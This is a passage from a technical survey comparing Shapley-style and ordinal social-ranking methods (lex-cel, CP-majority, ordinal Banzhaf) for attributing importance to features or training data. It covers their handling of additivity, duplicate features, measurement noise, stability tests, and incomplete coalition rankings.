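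Exchanging the results of whole swaps leaves the CP-majority ranking unchanged, but exchanging the places of single coalitions can change it. Aleandri and colleagues prove that neither kind of invariance implies the other, and they derive CP-majority from strict desirability, neutrality, equality of coalitions and *consistency after tiebreaks*. Consistency after tiebreaks requires that if two components tie under each of two coalitional rankings, breaking the same ties between coalitions in both rankings must leave the components comparing the same way in both. Lex-cel satisfies all four axioms except equality of coalitions.

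### The case against additivity

Additivity can't carry over directly, because the order of the coalitions under v + w depends on the sizes of the scores in v and w. Its closest ordinal counterparts are the consistency axioms that Suzuki and colleagues study, which concern merging several coalitional rankings.

Critics of the Shapley value don't see this as a loss. Gourvès and colleagues argue this by splitting the scores in the three-feature example into two parts: a base score of 7 for any coalition with feature 2 or feature 3, and a bonus of 3 if the coalition also contains feature 1.

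| | 123, 12, 13 | 23, 2, 3 | 1, ∅ | Shapley values of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Base score | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0, 7/2, 7/2 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 | 2, 4, 4 |

Feature 1 ranks first for the bonus, which no coalition can earn without it. For the base score, feature 1 is a null player, and features 2 and 3 are substitutes for each other. Under additivity, each value in the last row must be the sum of the values above it, which puts feature 1 last. Gourvès and colleagues see "no compelling reason" to add up such opposite roles, and they advise against additive methods when the goal is to avoid redundant features.

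The Shapley order in this example comes from additivity together with a particular choice of weights, not from additivity alone. Leave-one-out is also additive, but it gives 3, 0 and 0 for the bonus and nothing for the base score, so feature 1 stays first. Any semivalue ranks feature 1 above feature 2 here if it puts more than 70% of the combined weight on the swap with feature 3 present, because 0.7 × 3 equals 0.3 × 7. The Shapley value puts 50% on that swap, so it ranks feature 2 above feature 1.

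The two parts also conflict under lex-cel. Applied to the base score alone, it ranks features 2 and 3 above feature 1, since each belongs to four top-class coalitions and feature 1 belongs to three. It ranks feature 1 first overall only because the bonus separates the top class from the next one. The split has one part for each gap between scores, as in the threshold formula for semivalues, and lex-cel uses the lower gaps only to break ties left by the top gap.

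The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) presents a theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young that replaces additivity with *marginality*. This axiom requires a component to have the same value under two score functions if it makes the same marginal contributions under both. Only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality. A critic who wants values that add up to the full score must therefore explain why a component's value should depend on something besides its own contributions.

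*Feature Importance* argues more generally that there is no obvious reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an extreme case, in which a model multiplies its inputs. Suppose three independent inputs each have a mean of zero, and a coalition's score is the average prediction when only its members are known. For the inputs 1, 2 and 5, the prediction is 10, but every coalition except the full set scores 0. Each input therefore gets a Shapley value of 10/3, regardless of its size. Ordinal rules don't help, because the three inputs are interchangeable in every coalition and any method that satisfies symmetry must tie them.

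*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares many explanation methods, finds that methods searching directly for a good set of features have close analogues of symmetry and the null player axiom but not of efficiency or additivity. Unlike Shapley's four axioms, the properties they have don't single out one method.

### What additivity is good for

A bank may also want to use attribution to explain a single loan decision, then total each feature's attributions over a thousand decisions. Additivity makes that total meaningful. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* gives the example of a classifier tested on two datasets. If the score is a sum over cases, each Shapley value for the pooled data is the sum of the corresponding values for the two datasets.

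Without additivity, two datasets can agree on an order that the pooled data reverse. Suppose that a model has the following accuracies, in per cent, at two hospitals with equally many patients:

| Features used | a | a, c | b | b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 80 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Hospital 2 | 50 | 80 | 75 | 75 |
| Both together | 65 | 65 | 75 | 75 |

Lex-cel ranks a above b at each hospital, because the best coalition with exactly one of the two contains a. But it ranks b above a for all patients together, as does every other method that satisfies strict desirability. The Shapley and Banzhaf values put b first in all three rows. Lex-cel rankings computed separately for each hospital or patient therefore don't determine the overall ranking, even when they all agree.

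### Scores on which the methods agree

All of these disagreements disappear if each component has a fixed weight and a coalition's score is an increasing function f of the total:

v(S) = f(w₀ + the sum of the weights wᵢ of the components in S)

Replacing j by i changes the total by wᵢ − wⱼ, whatever else is in the coalition. If wᵢ is larger, the swap never lowers the score. If f is also strictly increasing, the swap always raises the score, so i is strictly more desirable. Every method in the table that satisfies strict desirability and symmetry then ranks the components by weight, and CP-majority has no cycles. Leave-one-out and solo scores give the same order, and solo scores take only n evaluations. The ordinal Banzhaf index, however, sorts components only into helpful, neutral and harmful, because a component with a positive weight improves every coalition and one with a negative weight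 worsens every coalition.

If f has flat stretches, replacing a component with one of larger weight may leave every coalition's value unchanged. Symmetry then ties the two components. The methods with both properties still agree with one another, although leave-one-out may produce more ties.

The three-feature example doesn't have this form. Feature 2 alone ranks above feature 1 alone, which would require w₂ > w₁, but the pair 13 ranks above the pair 23, which would require w₁ > w₂.

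*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls scores of this form "monotonically transformed modular functions" and proves that, for these scores, the k training examples with the highest Shapley values form the best training set of size k, for every k. The proof uses the same swap argument, so lex-cel or CP-majority would select equally good sets, and no ordinal rule could improve on the Shapley ranking for these scores.

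Some real scores are increasing functions of a sum of weights. One is whether a kernel classifier, which predicts by a weighted vote of the training examples, labels a given test case correctly. Each training example has a fixed weight for that case, positive if it favours the right label and negative if it counts against it, and the prediction is right when the weights add up to at least zero. Accuracy over many cases usually doesn't have this form, because the same training example has a different weight for each case.

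Clean data can be separated from bad under a weaker condition, namely that replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the score. Wang and colleagues prove that the clean examples then have the highest Shapley values, apart from ties, and form the best set of their size. Any method that satisfies symmetry and strict desirability also ranks them first. The condition does not determine how to order the clean examples among themselves.

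### When attribution selects no better than chance

Without assumptions about the score function, Shapley values are not enough to determine which of two coalitions is better. Wang and colleagues prove that for any list of values and any two different coalitions, neither empty nor full, some score function with exactly those Shapley values scores the first coalition at least as high as the second, while another with the same values scores it strictly lower. In the worst case, a test based on the values does no better than random guessing. The theorem also covers the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out.

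Clients can have the same Shapley values in two scenarios even when their coalitions score differently. For example, three clients might supply data for a test set drawn equally from sources A, B and C. In one scenario, each client covers a different source, so each member adds 1/3 to a coalition's score. In another, clients 1 and 2 both cover A and B, and client 3 covers C. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios. But all pairs score 2/3 in the first scenario, while in the second, clients 1 and 2 together score 2/3 and either of them paired with client 3 scores 1.

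Lex-cel distinguishes these scenarios. It ties the clients in the first and ranks client 3 top in the second, because client 3 belongs to all three of the best coalitions. But it could still rank client 3 top when coalition 12 beats coalition 13, which might well happen if the coalition containing only client 3 beat every other coalition.

How often selection by Shapley value fails in practice depends on the data. In experiments with logistic regression, Wang and colleagues compared training sets chosen this way with 50,000 random sets of each size. On clean data, the chosen sets did about as well as the average random set and much worse than the best one. When the researchers flipped a large share of the labels, the chosen sets came close to the best random set or beat it. This fits the result about clean and bad examples, because mislabelled data create large and consistent differences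 in quality.

They also fitted a function of the weighted-sum form to the scores of 200 noisy versions of each dataset. Selection by Shapley value tended to be better when the fit was closer, and the results varied widely when it was poor. A poor fit doesn't guarantee failure, since the weighted-sum form is sufficient for good selection but not necessary.

Part of their analysis explains when to expect a close fit. Draw a random coalition and switch each component in or out with probability (1 − ρ)/2. If c is the correlation between the scores before and after, the best-fitting function leaves at most this share of the variance in scores unexplained:

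(1 − c) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.8, each component switches with probability 10%. If the scores still have a correlation of 0.95, the unexplained share is at most 0.05/0.36, or about 14%. A close fit suggests that the attribution methods will mostly agree, though lex-cel could still differ from the rest because a single coalition can decide one of its comparisons.

In a later paper, *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe that training sets with the same total Shapley value can have quite different accuracies. Total value and accuracy are much more closely related on a single test case. The paper proves this under the assumption that each training example either never hurts or never helps on that case, and finds that this assumption is rarely violated. The assumption is looser than the weighted-sum form because the examples' contributions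 can be ordered differently in different coalitions.

Averaging the values over test cases would give the ordinary Shapley values, by additivity. Tian and colleagues therefore add the chosen examples' values separately for each case and apply a concave function to each total, so that further help counts for less on a case that the chosen examples already handle well. They then pick examples one at a time to maximise the sum of the results over all cases. In their experiments, this selected substantially better training sets than the usual method of taking the examples with the highest values.

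These results support the critics of additivity on selection, but they don't favour replacing one ranking with another. In the three-feature example, the best single feature is 2 or 3, and the best pair is feature 1 with either of them. The order 2, 1, 3 would give the best choice at both sizes. No method that satisfies symmetry can return this order, because features 2 and 3 are duplicates and have to tie. Picking one feature at a time finds it, because feature 2 scores 7 alone and only feature 1 then adds anything.

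## What is lost when magnitudes are discarded

The same coalitional ranking can describe two very different situations. The table compares the scores from the three-feature example with a second set, the accuracies of a classifier.

| Coalitions | Original scores | Accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 123, 12, 13 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 23, 2, 3 | 7 | 0.90 |
| 1, ∅ | 0 | 0.50 |

In the original scores, feature 1 adds 3 points out of 10 to any coalition that contains feature 2 or 3. In the accuracies, it adds at most one percentage point, while either feature 2 or feature 3 takes the model from guessing to 90%. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4 for the original scores and about 0.007, 0.202 and 0.202 for the accuracies.

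Any social ranking rule takes only the order of the coalitions as input, and that order is the same in both columns, so the rule must return the same answer for both. Lex-cel ranks feature 1 first in both, dual lex-cel ranks it last, and CP-majority ties all three features.

The loss matters most when someone acts on the ranking. An engineer with room for one feature who follows lex-cel picks feature 1 and gets an accuracy of 0.50 instead of 0.90. With room for two, lex-cel leads to 0.91, while the two features with the highest Shapley values give 0.90. Following lex-cel therefore loses 40 points with one feature and gains one point with two. With the original scores, it loses 7 and gains 3. The engineer can't tell from the coalitional ranking which of these trade-offs applies.

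If a pair of components passes the threshold test of Doignon and colleagues, no increasing rescaling can reverse its Shapley or Banzhaf order, so discarding magnitudes loses only the size of the lead. How much this loss matters depends on the use. Diehl and Wilson distinguish decisions based on the size of data values, such as payments, from decisions based on rank, such as crediting the top contributors or filtering out the lowest-valued data. An ordinal rule can support the rank-based decisions, but a filter that drops the lowest-valued tenth of the data does so whether those data ruin the model or are nearly as good as the rest.

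### Why duplicates fall behind

Lex-cel ranks feature 1 first because features 2 and 3 are duplicates. Without feature 3, the coalitional ranking would be 12 ≻ 2 ≻ {1, ∅}. Features 1 and 2 would tie in the top class, and feature 2 would rank first because it also reaches the second class alone. Adding feature 3 back drops feature 2 below feature 1, although feature 2 carries the same information as before. This happens because a coalition needs feature 1 to reach the top class but only one of the two duplicates.

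Shapley values also penalise duplicates, but the penalty depends on the magnitudes. Suppose there are m identical copies of the strong feature, counting the original, and feature 1 adds g to any coalition that contains at least one copy and nothing otherwise. At least one copy comes before feature 1 in m/(m + 1) of the joining orders, so feature 1's Shapley value is g × m/(m + 1). The copies equally share the rest of the difference between the full set's score and the empty coalition's. Feature 1 therefore overtakes them when m × g exceeds that difference, which takes 4 copies with the original scores and 42 with the accuracies.

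| Method | Copies needed before feature 1 leads, original scores | Copies needed, accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Lex-cel | 2 | 2 |
| CP-majority | 3 | 3 |
| Banzhaf | 3 | 7 |
| Shapley | 4 | 42 |
| Dual lex-cel | never | never |

Ranking duplicates low is useful for building a small model, which needs only one copy, but it is misleading about what an existing model relies on. If a lender's model uses both a postcode and the name of the neighbourhood, an auditor may find both ranked below some minor feature, even though the model would be nearly useless without location. Similarly, a part of a neural network can seem unimportant because another part compensates for its loss.

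If the analyst knows which features are copies, merging them into one component D solves the problem. The only swap left compares D alone with feature 1 alone, so every rule that satisfies strict desirability ranks D first in both cases. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) recommend a similar approach for SHAP, reporting the total for a group of correlated features and describing its members as interchangeable. They add that any member will do for variable selection. An ordinal rule can rank the group but can't supply its total.

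Copies in real data are rarely exact, so the analyst has to decide how similar two features must be before merging them. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping features whose correlation is above 0.5 in absolute value. They also prove that if retraining can produce one model that relies more on feature A and another that relies more on its near-copy B, no single ranking can order every pair, stay the same after retraining and agree with each model. A fixed ranking that places either feature above the other contradicts one of the models.

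In an experiment with 50 gradient-boosted models of breast cancer data, two features with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, did so in only 2%, because one of the two was clearly more important. Ordinal rules have the same problem. When features A and B are nearly interchangeable, replacing A with B barely changes a coalition's score, so small changes in training can decide which coalition ranks higher.

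*MCIR* (2026) contains a test that would also suit ordinal rules. The test adds up to 32 slightly noisy copies of one feature, most of them correlated with it at 0.98 or more, and measures how much the ranking of the original features changes, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal).

### Noise at the top of the ranking

Measured scores rarely tie exactly, so the top class often contains a single coalition. Lex-cel then places every member of that coalition above every component outside it. When many coalitions are about equally good, the one with the highest measured score usually ranks first by luck. Suppose all 1,024 coalitions of ten components had the same true accuracy, and training added independent random errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest measured score would be more than three points too high on average. About half the time, the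 top six coalitions, which rank there only by luck, would determine the entire order of the ten components.

Lex-cel reduces to leave-one-out when the true scores are monotone and far enough apart. Noise then matters in the few comparisons between the largest coalitions.

Suppose each accuracy in the first table has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. These errors affect the methods differently.

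- Lex-cel ranks feature 1 above feature 2 only if 13 measures higher than both 2 and 23, which happens about 63% of the time.
- CP-majority ties the two features 76% of the time and ranks feature 2 first otherwise.
- The Shapley and Banzhaf values practically always rank feature 2 first, because its lead of 0.195 is almost twenty times the standard deviation of the noise in that lead.

Averaging sixteen training runs for each coalition would make lex-cel rank feature 1 first more than 99% of the time, but the ranking would still depend on a true difference of one percentage point.

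CP-majority handles one kind of noise much better than lex-cel because it bases each decision on many comparisons. With ten components, it compares each pair through 256 swaps, which involve 512 coalitions. Suppose these coalitions differ in quality only in that those with i are better than those with j by half a standard deviation of the noise. Component i then has a 64% chance of winning each swap, but it fails to win the overall vote less than once in 100,000 times. Lex-cel relies on the highest of the 512 measurements and ranks i above j about 83% of the time.

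Because CP-majority ignores the size of each win, noisy near-ties can outweigh a few large gaps. Suppose that i is 20 percentage points better than j in ten swaps and exactly as good in the other 246. Without noise, i wins 10–0. With errors of one point, each of the 246 ties is equally likely to go either way, and j comes out ahead about a quarter of the time. The Banzhaf value hardly ever ranks j above i, because i's average lead is nearly nine times the standard deviation of the noise in that average.

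Strict desirability makes ordinal rules vulnerable to unreliable comparisons, because a single swap can decide which of two elements ranks higher when all the other swaps are ties. Aleandri and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of some comparisons can be questioned, for instance when a coalition is unlikely to form. Measurement error also makes comparisons less reliable, and it breaks the ties assumed by the axiom. Diehl and Wilson point out that semivalues are affected too, since unstable retraining leaves the comparisons behind them poorly defined.

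### Treating close scores as ties

An obvious remedy is to treat two coalitions as tied when their scores differ by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the six best coalitions in the accuracy example form one class. Features 2 and 3 each belong to four of them and feature 1 to three, so lex-cel now ranks feature 1 last. CP-majority also ranks it last, because 13 and 23 are now tied, which leaves only the comparison between features 1 and 2 on their own, and feature 2 wins that.

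This result may be more sensible, but it is no longer purely ordinal, because a tolerance can separate the two columns of the table only by using some information about magnitude. The tolerance also makes the result depend on scale again. Suppose an analyst treats root mean squared errors of 2.0 and 2.3 as different but 7.0 and 7.1 as tied. Expressed as mean squared errors, the first pair differs by 1.29 and the second by 1.41, so any fixed tolerance on that scale that separates the first pair also separates the second.

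A further difficulty is that being indistinguishable is not transitive. With a tolerance of one point, 0.91 ties with 0.90, and 0.90 ties with 0.89, but 0.91 is better than 0.89. Lex-cel needs equivalence classes, and these ties don't form any. There are several ways to force them into classes, each with a cost:

- Joining every chain of ties can merge coalitions that are far apart. If there were a coalition at every percentage point from 0.50 to 0.91, all of them would tie.
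- Rounding avoids chains but can separate nearly equal scores.
- One can also start from the best score, tie everything within the tolerance of it, and repeat with what remains. The boundaries then depend on the luckiest measurement.

CP-majority avoids this difficulty because it does not need classes. It can apply the tolerance to each swap separately and ignore any swap whose difference falls within it, although the size of the tolerance still affects the result.

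If two coalitions count as tied whenever a significance test can't tell them apart, the tolerance shrinks as the number of repetitions grows, until even a trivial difference counts. The test can show that a difference exists, but somebody still has to judge whether it is large enough to matter. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) gives an example from ordinary attribution. It compares how SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, respond when numerical features are grouped into bins. With 120 paired cases, nearly all the planned tests were significant, yet the top of the feature ranking never moved. In one condition the median change in SHAP values was about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking.

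### Tests of attribution rankings

Most statistical tests for attribution rankings are designed for cardinal methods. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) studies the error that arises when Shapley values are estimated from a random sample of coalitions. Its test first checks whether the top feature's value is reliably higher than all the others. If so, it checks the second feature against those below it, and continues down the ranking until a check fails. The test returns the number of top places in the ranking that one can trust.

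In one experiment, neural networks were trained on five datasets, and the Shapley values for 30 test cases from each dataset were estimated 50 times per case with each of two sampling methods. No case had an error rate above the permitted level, whether 5%, 10% or 20%. But the test often verified very little of the ranking. For more than a quarter of the cases from the German Credit data, which have 20 features, it couldn't verify even the top feature at the 5% level. The median number of verified places was one at the 5% level and two at the 20% level, and the most for any case was six.

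More sampling can help separate two features, but under Goldwasser and Hooker's formula the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between their values, so halving the gap quadruples the number. Their more efficient algorithm concentrates sampling on pairs that are close in value and near the top of the ranking.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure something similar by running each method 50 times on each of 50 cases and checking how much the features' distributions of values overlap. A ranking is reliable down to the last place where the overlaps are still small enough, so the user again has to choose a threshold. On two of their four datasets, SHAP values were almost identical from run to run. Both studies keep the model fixed, so they don't show whether the rankings would stay the same after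 retraining.

To test how retraining affects the ranking, Caraker and colleagues compute SHAP values for several models trained with different seeds. For each pair of features, they divide the average difference in SHAP value by its standard error and call the order unreliable if the result is below 1.96. They recommend five models for a first check and at least 25 for an average ranking. Even 25 can be too few for nearly identical features. Averages over 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time about the order of two breast cancer features with a correlation of 0.98.

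### Reporting only the stable pairs

The same idea can be adapted to ordinal rules:

1. Score every coalition several times, with a new random seed and, if possible, new test cases each time. Within each repetition, use the same test cases for all coalitions, so that a hard batch lowers all the scores together.
2. Draw from these repetitions at random with replacement until there are as many as before. Average each coalition's scores over the draw, rank the coalitions and apply the rule.
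3. Repeat the second step a thousand times, which needs no new training.
4. Report that i ranks above j only if it does so in at least 95% of the draws, and leave the other pairs undecided.

Two components that a method leaves tied are not necessarily equal. Suzuki studies a version of lex-cel that uses several coalitional rankings. It places one component above another only if that component ranks higher under at least one of them and lower under none. In an example with separate rankings for research and teaching, researcher 3 comes out above researcher 2, while researcher 1 ties with both. If those ties meant equality, researchers 2 and 3 would also be equal, which contradicts their order.

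The reported pairs could form a cycle, but a high threshold makes this unlikely. If k components form a cycle and the rule never produces cycles within a single draw, each draw must contradict at least one of the k links, so some link fails in at least 1/k of the draws. With a threshold of 95%, a cycle needs at least 20 components. This bound does not apply to CP-majority, because a single draw can contain a cycle.

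*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter standard, keeping only the comparisons on which all well-performing models agree. In its example, two features play identical roles in the true function, but four of five neural networks rank the second above the first. Averaging the networks' attributions also puts the second feature ahead, whereas requiring agreement leaves the pair unranked. The network that disagreed had the second-lowest test error of the five, so there was no good reason to ignore it. Someone still has to choose how much error a good model may have. *RoSHAP* (2026) instead builds stability into the score, so that features with strong and consistent SHAP values rank higher and the ranking is still complete.

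Agreement in 95% of the draws does not give 95% confidence in an order, because the draws are centred on the measured scores and reproduce any random error in them. If two components truly tie under a method that averages many comparisons, their measured values will still differ by more than 1.645 standard errors about 10% of the time, and the procedure will then report a stable order that doesn't exist. Ten equally good components form 45 pairs, so one should expect four or five such errors.

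Neuhof and Benjamini (*Confident Feature Ranking*, 2023) found in simulations that intervals based only on resampled ranks can miss the true ranks too often. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) reports a similar failure for another simulation-based method, whose intervals are reliable only when the true means are far enough apart.

Neuhof and Benjamini's method compares every pair of features with a paired t-test, then applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features that rank significantly above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that rank significantly below it. In their simulations, these intervals contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time when the target was 90%, so they are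 wider than necessary.

A model of bicycle rentals shows how the ranking of features can depend on the sample. SHAP values calculated from samples of 50 cases gave one order of the features in 69.4% of samples and another, with the month and working-day features swapped, in 29.1%. Rank intervals show this uncertainty, which a single bar chart of the values would hide.

The method applies directly to rules that give each component a number, such as CP-Borda or the ordinal Banzhaf index. One calculates the numbers separately for each repetition and tests the differences between components. This is far easier than testing the coalitions themselves, because ten components form 45 pairs, while their 1,024 coalitions form 523,776. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) constructs rank intervals for language models from their benchmark scores, and one could do the same for coalitions.

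Lex-cel gives no number to average, so one has to count the repetitions in which i ranks above j. If the two were equally likely to come first, eleven repetitions would all agree about once in 1,000 times. With ten components, eleven unanimous repetitions are just enough to pass the first step of Holm's correction at the 5% level, and ten would be too few. The count tests which component usually ranks higher in a single noisy repetition, which is slightly different from what the resampling procedure tests. Lex-cel may then rank members of coalitions with highly variable scores too high, because those coalitions reach the top more often than their average scores would justify.

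## Working with incomplete or multiple coalition rankings

Ten components form 1,023 non-empty coalitions, and twenty form 1,048,575. An engineer limited to 200 training runs can score about a fifth of the coalitions in the first case and 0.02% in the second. Most social ranking rules still produce a result when some coalitions have no score, but the gaps affect each rule differently.

In the three-feature example, suppose nobody has scored the coalition 13. The other coalitions keep their classes:

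{123, 12} ≻ {23, 2, 3} ≻ {1, ∅}

Features 2 and 3 are exact duplicates, so they ought to tie.

| Rule | With every coalition | Without 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Lex-cel | 1 first, 2 and 3 tie | 2, 1, 3 |
| Borda rule | All tie | 2 first, 1 and 3 tie |
| Ordinal Banzhaf | 1 first, 2 and 3 tie | 1 and 2 tie, 3 last |
| CP-majority | All tie | 2 beats 1, 3 ties with both |

Lex-cel counts memberships, and feature 3 has lost one in the top class, so feature 2 rises from joint last to first. The Borda rule adds up points, and feature 3 no longer gets any for 13. The ordinal Banzhaf index loses an addition in which feature 3 improved the score. Only CP-majority keeps the duplicate features 2 and 3 level, because it ignores the comparison between 12 and 13 when either has no score. But it also loses the comparison of 13 with 23, which was feature 1's only win over feature 2, so feature 2 now beats feature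 1 by 1–0.

Uneven coverage therefore biases any rule that counts memberships. Suppose one coalition in ten reaches the top class, regardless of its members. A component that appears in 60 scored coalitions will average six top-class memberships, while an equally good one that appears in 30 will average three. Dividing each count by the component's number of appearances removes this advantage, but not the effect of which coalitions are missing. In the example, two thirds of feature 1's scored coalitions are in the top class, half of feature 2's and a third of feature 3's, so the duplicates still get different scores.

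Lex-cel can even reward a component for an extra failure. Suzuki and colleagues, in *Consistencies in Social Ranking*, give this partial ranking:

{3} ≻ {1, 13, 2}

Neither component 1 nor component 2 belongs to the top coalition. Component 1 has two coalitions in the bottom class and component 2 has one, so lex-cel ranks 1 above 2. If the bottom class is then split so that {2} is above the other two coalitions, lex-cel ranks 2 first. This violates independence from the worst set, one of the four axioms that together only lex-cel satisfies when every coalition is ranked. The violation can't occur with complete data, because every component then belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, so two components with equal counts in all the higher classes must also have equal counts in the worst one.

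### Why a coalition is missing

How to treat a coalition missing from the ranking depends on why it is missing. Haret and colleagues distinguish coalitions that a manager never formed from coalitions that never formed because their members refused to work together. Only the second kind of absence is evidence against the members. Similarly, a training run may be missing because nobody started it or because it crashed. If the components involved caused the crash, the run probably belongs in the worst class, since leaving it out would hide a failure.

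For gaps of the first kind, they propose a variant called *informative CP-majority*, which gives priority to the coalitions S that allow the most comparisons. The *ignorance* of S is the number of components outside S whose addition to S has no comparable alternative. The rule compares i and j using only the swaps on coalitions with the lowest ignorance, and moves on to coalitions with higher ignorance if those swaps split evenly.

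In their example, a department has ranked ten research teams drawn from five people:

2345, 245, 1234, 13, 12, 23, 145, 35, 24, 14

Only two swaps compare researchers 1 and 5. Researcher 1 wins when the partner is 3 (13 against 35), and 5 wins when the partners are 2, 3 and 4 (2345 against 1234), so CP-majority ties them. The group 234 has an ignorance of zero, because 1 and 5 are the only people outside it and the department has ranked both resulting teams. Researcher 3 alone has an ignorance of one, since nobody has ranked 34. The variant prefers the group with lower ignorance, so it ranks 5 above 1. This preference tends to favour large groups, because they have few outsiders. A group with all but two of the components needs only two scores to reach zero ignorance, while a single component needs n − 1.

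### Axioms for an arbitrary set of coalitions

Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti's paper studies rules that have to work for any set of comparable coalitions. Its main conditions concern two batches of coalitions with no coalition in common. If i ranks at least as high as j in each batch, it should also do so after someone combines the batches, and it should rank strictly higher if it did in either one. The conditions differ in how the batches combine:

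- *Concatenation consistency* covers the case where every coalition in one batch ranks above every coalition in the other.
- *Top-aligned consistency* covers the case where the best classes of the two batches merge, then the second-best classes, and so on.
- *Consistency* without qualification covers every way of interleaving the batches that preserves the order within each.

Lex-cel meets all of them. Suzuki and colleagues prove that it is the only rule that satisfies the first two together with four further conditions. The first two of these four are neutrality and a form of coalitional anonymity. The third requires that, when there are only two classes, a component in some top-class coalition ranks above a component in none. The fourth, which replaces independence from the worst set, requires that adding coalitions below all the existing ones doesn't change a strict order between components.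 An engineer can therefore safely add poor coalitions to the bottom of a partial ranking, but it isn't safe to leave the bottom class unsorted.

They also characterize *sign lex-cel*, which records only whether a component appears in each class. Repeated appearances in one class therefore no longer help, which removes part of the coverage bias. In the example above, sign lex-cel ties components 1 and 2 until the bottom class splits. But it also discards a lot of information. In another example from the paper, one component ranks first because it appears in all three classes, including the worst, while two others appear only in the upper two.

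CP-majority fails all of these consistency conditions. A slightly corrected version of one of the paper's examples shows how:

Batch 1: 1 ≻ {2, 24, 234}

Batch 2: 13 ≻ {23, 14, 134}

Component 1 beats component 2 by 1–0 in each batch. If all of batch 1 ranks above all of batch 2, combining them adds two new swaps, 24 against 14 and 234 against 134. Component 2 wins both, so the overall result is a 2–2 tie. Whether this counts against CP-majority is debatable, because the new swaps are evidence that neither batch contained, and a rule can reasonably respond to them. In practice, even if CP-majority gives the same result on two separate sets of experiments, it may give a different result when they are combined.

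### Recovering a known order

Ravier and colleagues tested rules on partial data by creating cases where they knew the right answer. They drew a random order of items and extended it to a ranking of all coalitions, using one of five methods. Two methods compare coalitions by their worst and best members, two compare all members in turn from one end, and one adds up points. They then deleted coalitions until a chosen percentage remained, always removing at least two of the single-item coalitions, and tested how well lex-cel, CP-majority and the ordinal Banzhaf index recovered the original order. They ran 10,000 trials each for four and eight items.

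They also proved that, in the worst case, lex-cel can return the exact reverse of the true order. Suppose the true order is 1, 2, 3 and only two coalitions remain, with coalition 23 ranked above coalition 3. Item 3 belongs to both, item 2 to one and item 1 to neither, so lex-cel returns 3, 2, 1. The best item comes last because neither remaining coalition contains it. CP-majority has no usable swap, so it ties all three items.

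CP-majority never reverses the true order of a pair in this setting, although it may tie the two items. This is because none of the five methods lowers a set's place when a better item replaces a worse one, so every observed swap favours the better item or is a tie. This guarantee depends on the test having no interactions or noise. Where i helps some coalitions and j helps others, the few swaps that remain can easily favour the wrong component.

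In the experiments, lex-cel recovered the complete order more often with four items and few coalitions, while CP-majority did better throughout with eight items. When coalitions were ranked by adding up points, CP-majority found the exact order in more than half of the trials with only 20% of the coalitions. No rule could find it with less than 60% when coalitions were ranked by their best and worst members.

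Recovering the exact order is a strict test, so Ravier and colleagues also counted the pairs that each rule got wrong, including true differences that it reported as ties. By this measure, CP-majority was the worst of the three when few coalitions remained, because it tied many pairs. Breaking its ties with another rule gave fewer errors than any rule alone. Lex-cel was the better tie-breaker for most of the extension methods, while the ordinal Banzhaf index was better for those based on best and worst members.

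Breaking CP-majority's ties with lex-cel loses CP-majority's guarantee and can produce cycles. Suppose the true order is d, e, a, b, c, and the remaining coalitions, from best to worst, are bde, cd, a, b. The only usable swap among a, b and c puts a above b. Lex-cel breaks the other two ties by ranking b above c and c above a, which completes a cycle.

Sometimes all the available coalitions have the same size, as with line-ups in team sports. The ordinal Banzhaf index then scores every item zero, because it needs coalitions that differ by one member. Lex-cel was slightly better than CP-majority with very little data, but CP-majority soon did better as data increased, and the combination was best. All methods did better when the size was close to half the number of items, where there are most coalitions. They did poorly on coalitions with a single item missing, because there are only n of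 these and each deletion removes a large share of the evidence.

### Turning pairwise judgements into a ranking

Lex-cel and the Borda rule need a coalitional ranking, so data consisting of preferences between two outputs must first be converted into one. If the judgements never contradict one another, merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists, can order the 1,024 coalitions of ten components with at most 9,217 judgements. CP-majority compares only coalitions of equal size, so each size can be sorted separately, which takes at most 6,501 judgements. Judging every swap directly would take 11,520. Sorting takes fewer because the remaining answers follow by transitivity.

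Real judges do contradict themselves. Suppose one prefers 12 to 13, 13 to 23, and 23 to 12. There are several ways to proceed:

- *Tie the coalitions in the cycle.* Lex-cel then ties the three components too, if nothing else separates them. With many judgements, long cycles can merge most of the ranking into one class.
- *Discard the least certain judgement.* If this is the preference for 23 over 12, the order becomes 12, 13, 23 and lex-cel ranks the components 1, 2, 3. Discarding the preference for 12 over 13 instead gives 13, 23, 12, and lex-cel ranks them 3, 1, 2.
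- *Repeat the judgements and fit a model.* The Bradley–Terry model gives each coalition a strength and assumes that S beats T with probability eˢ/(eˢ + eᵗ), where s and t are the strengths of S and T. Sorting the fitted strengths always gives a ranking.

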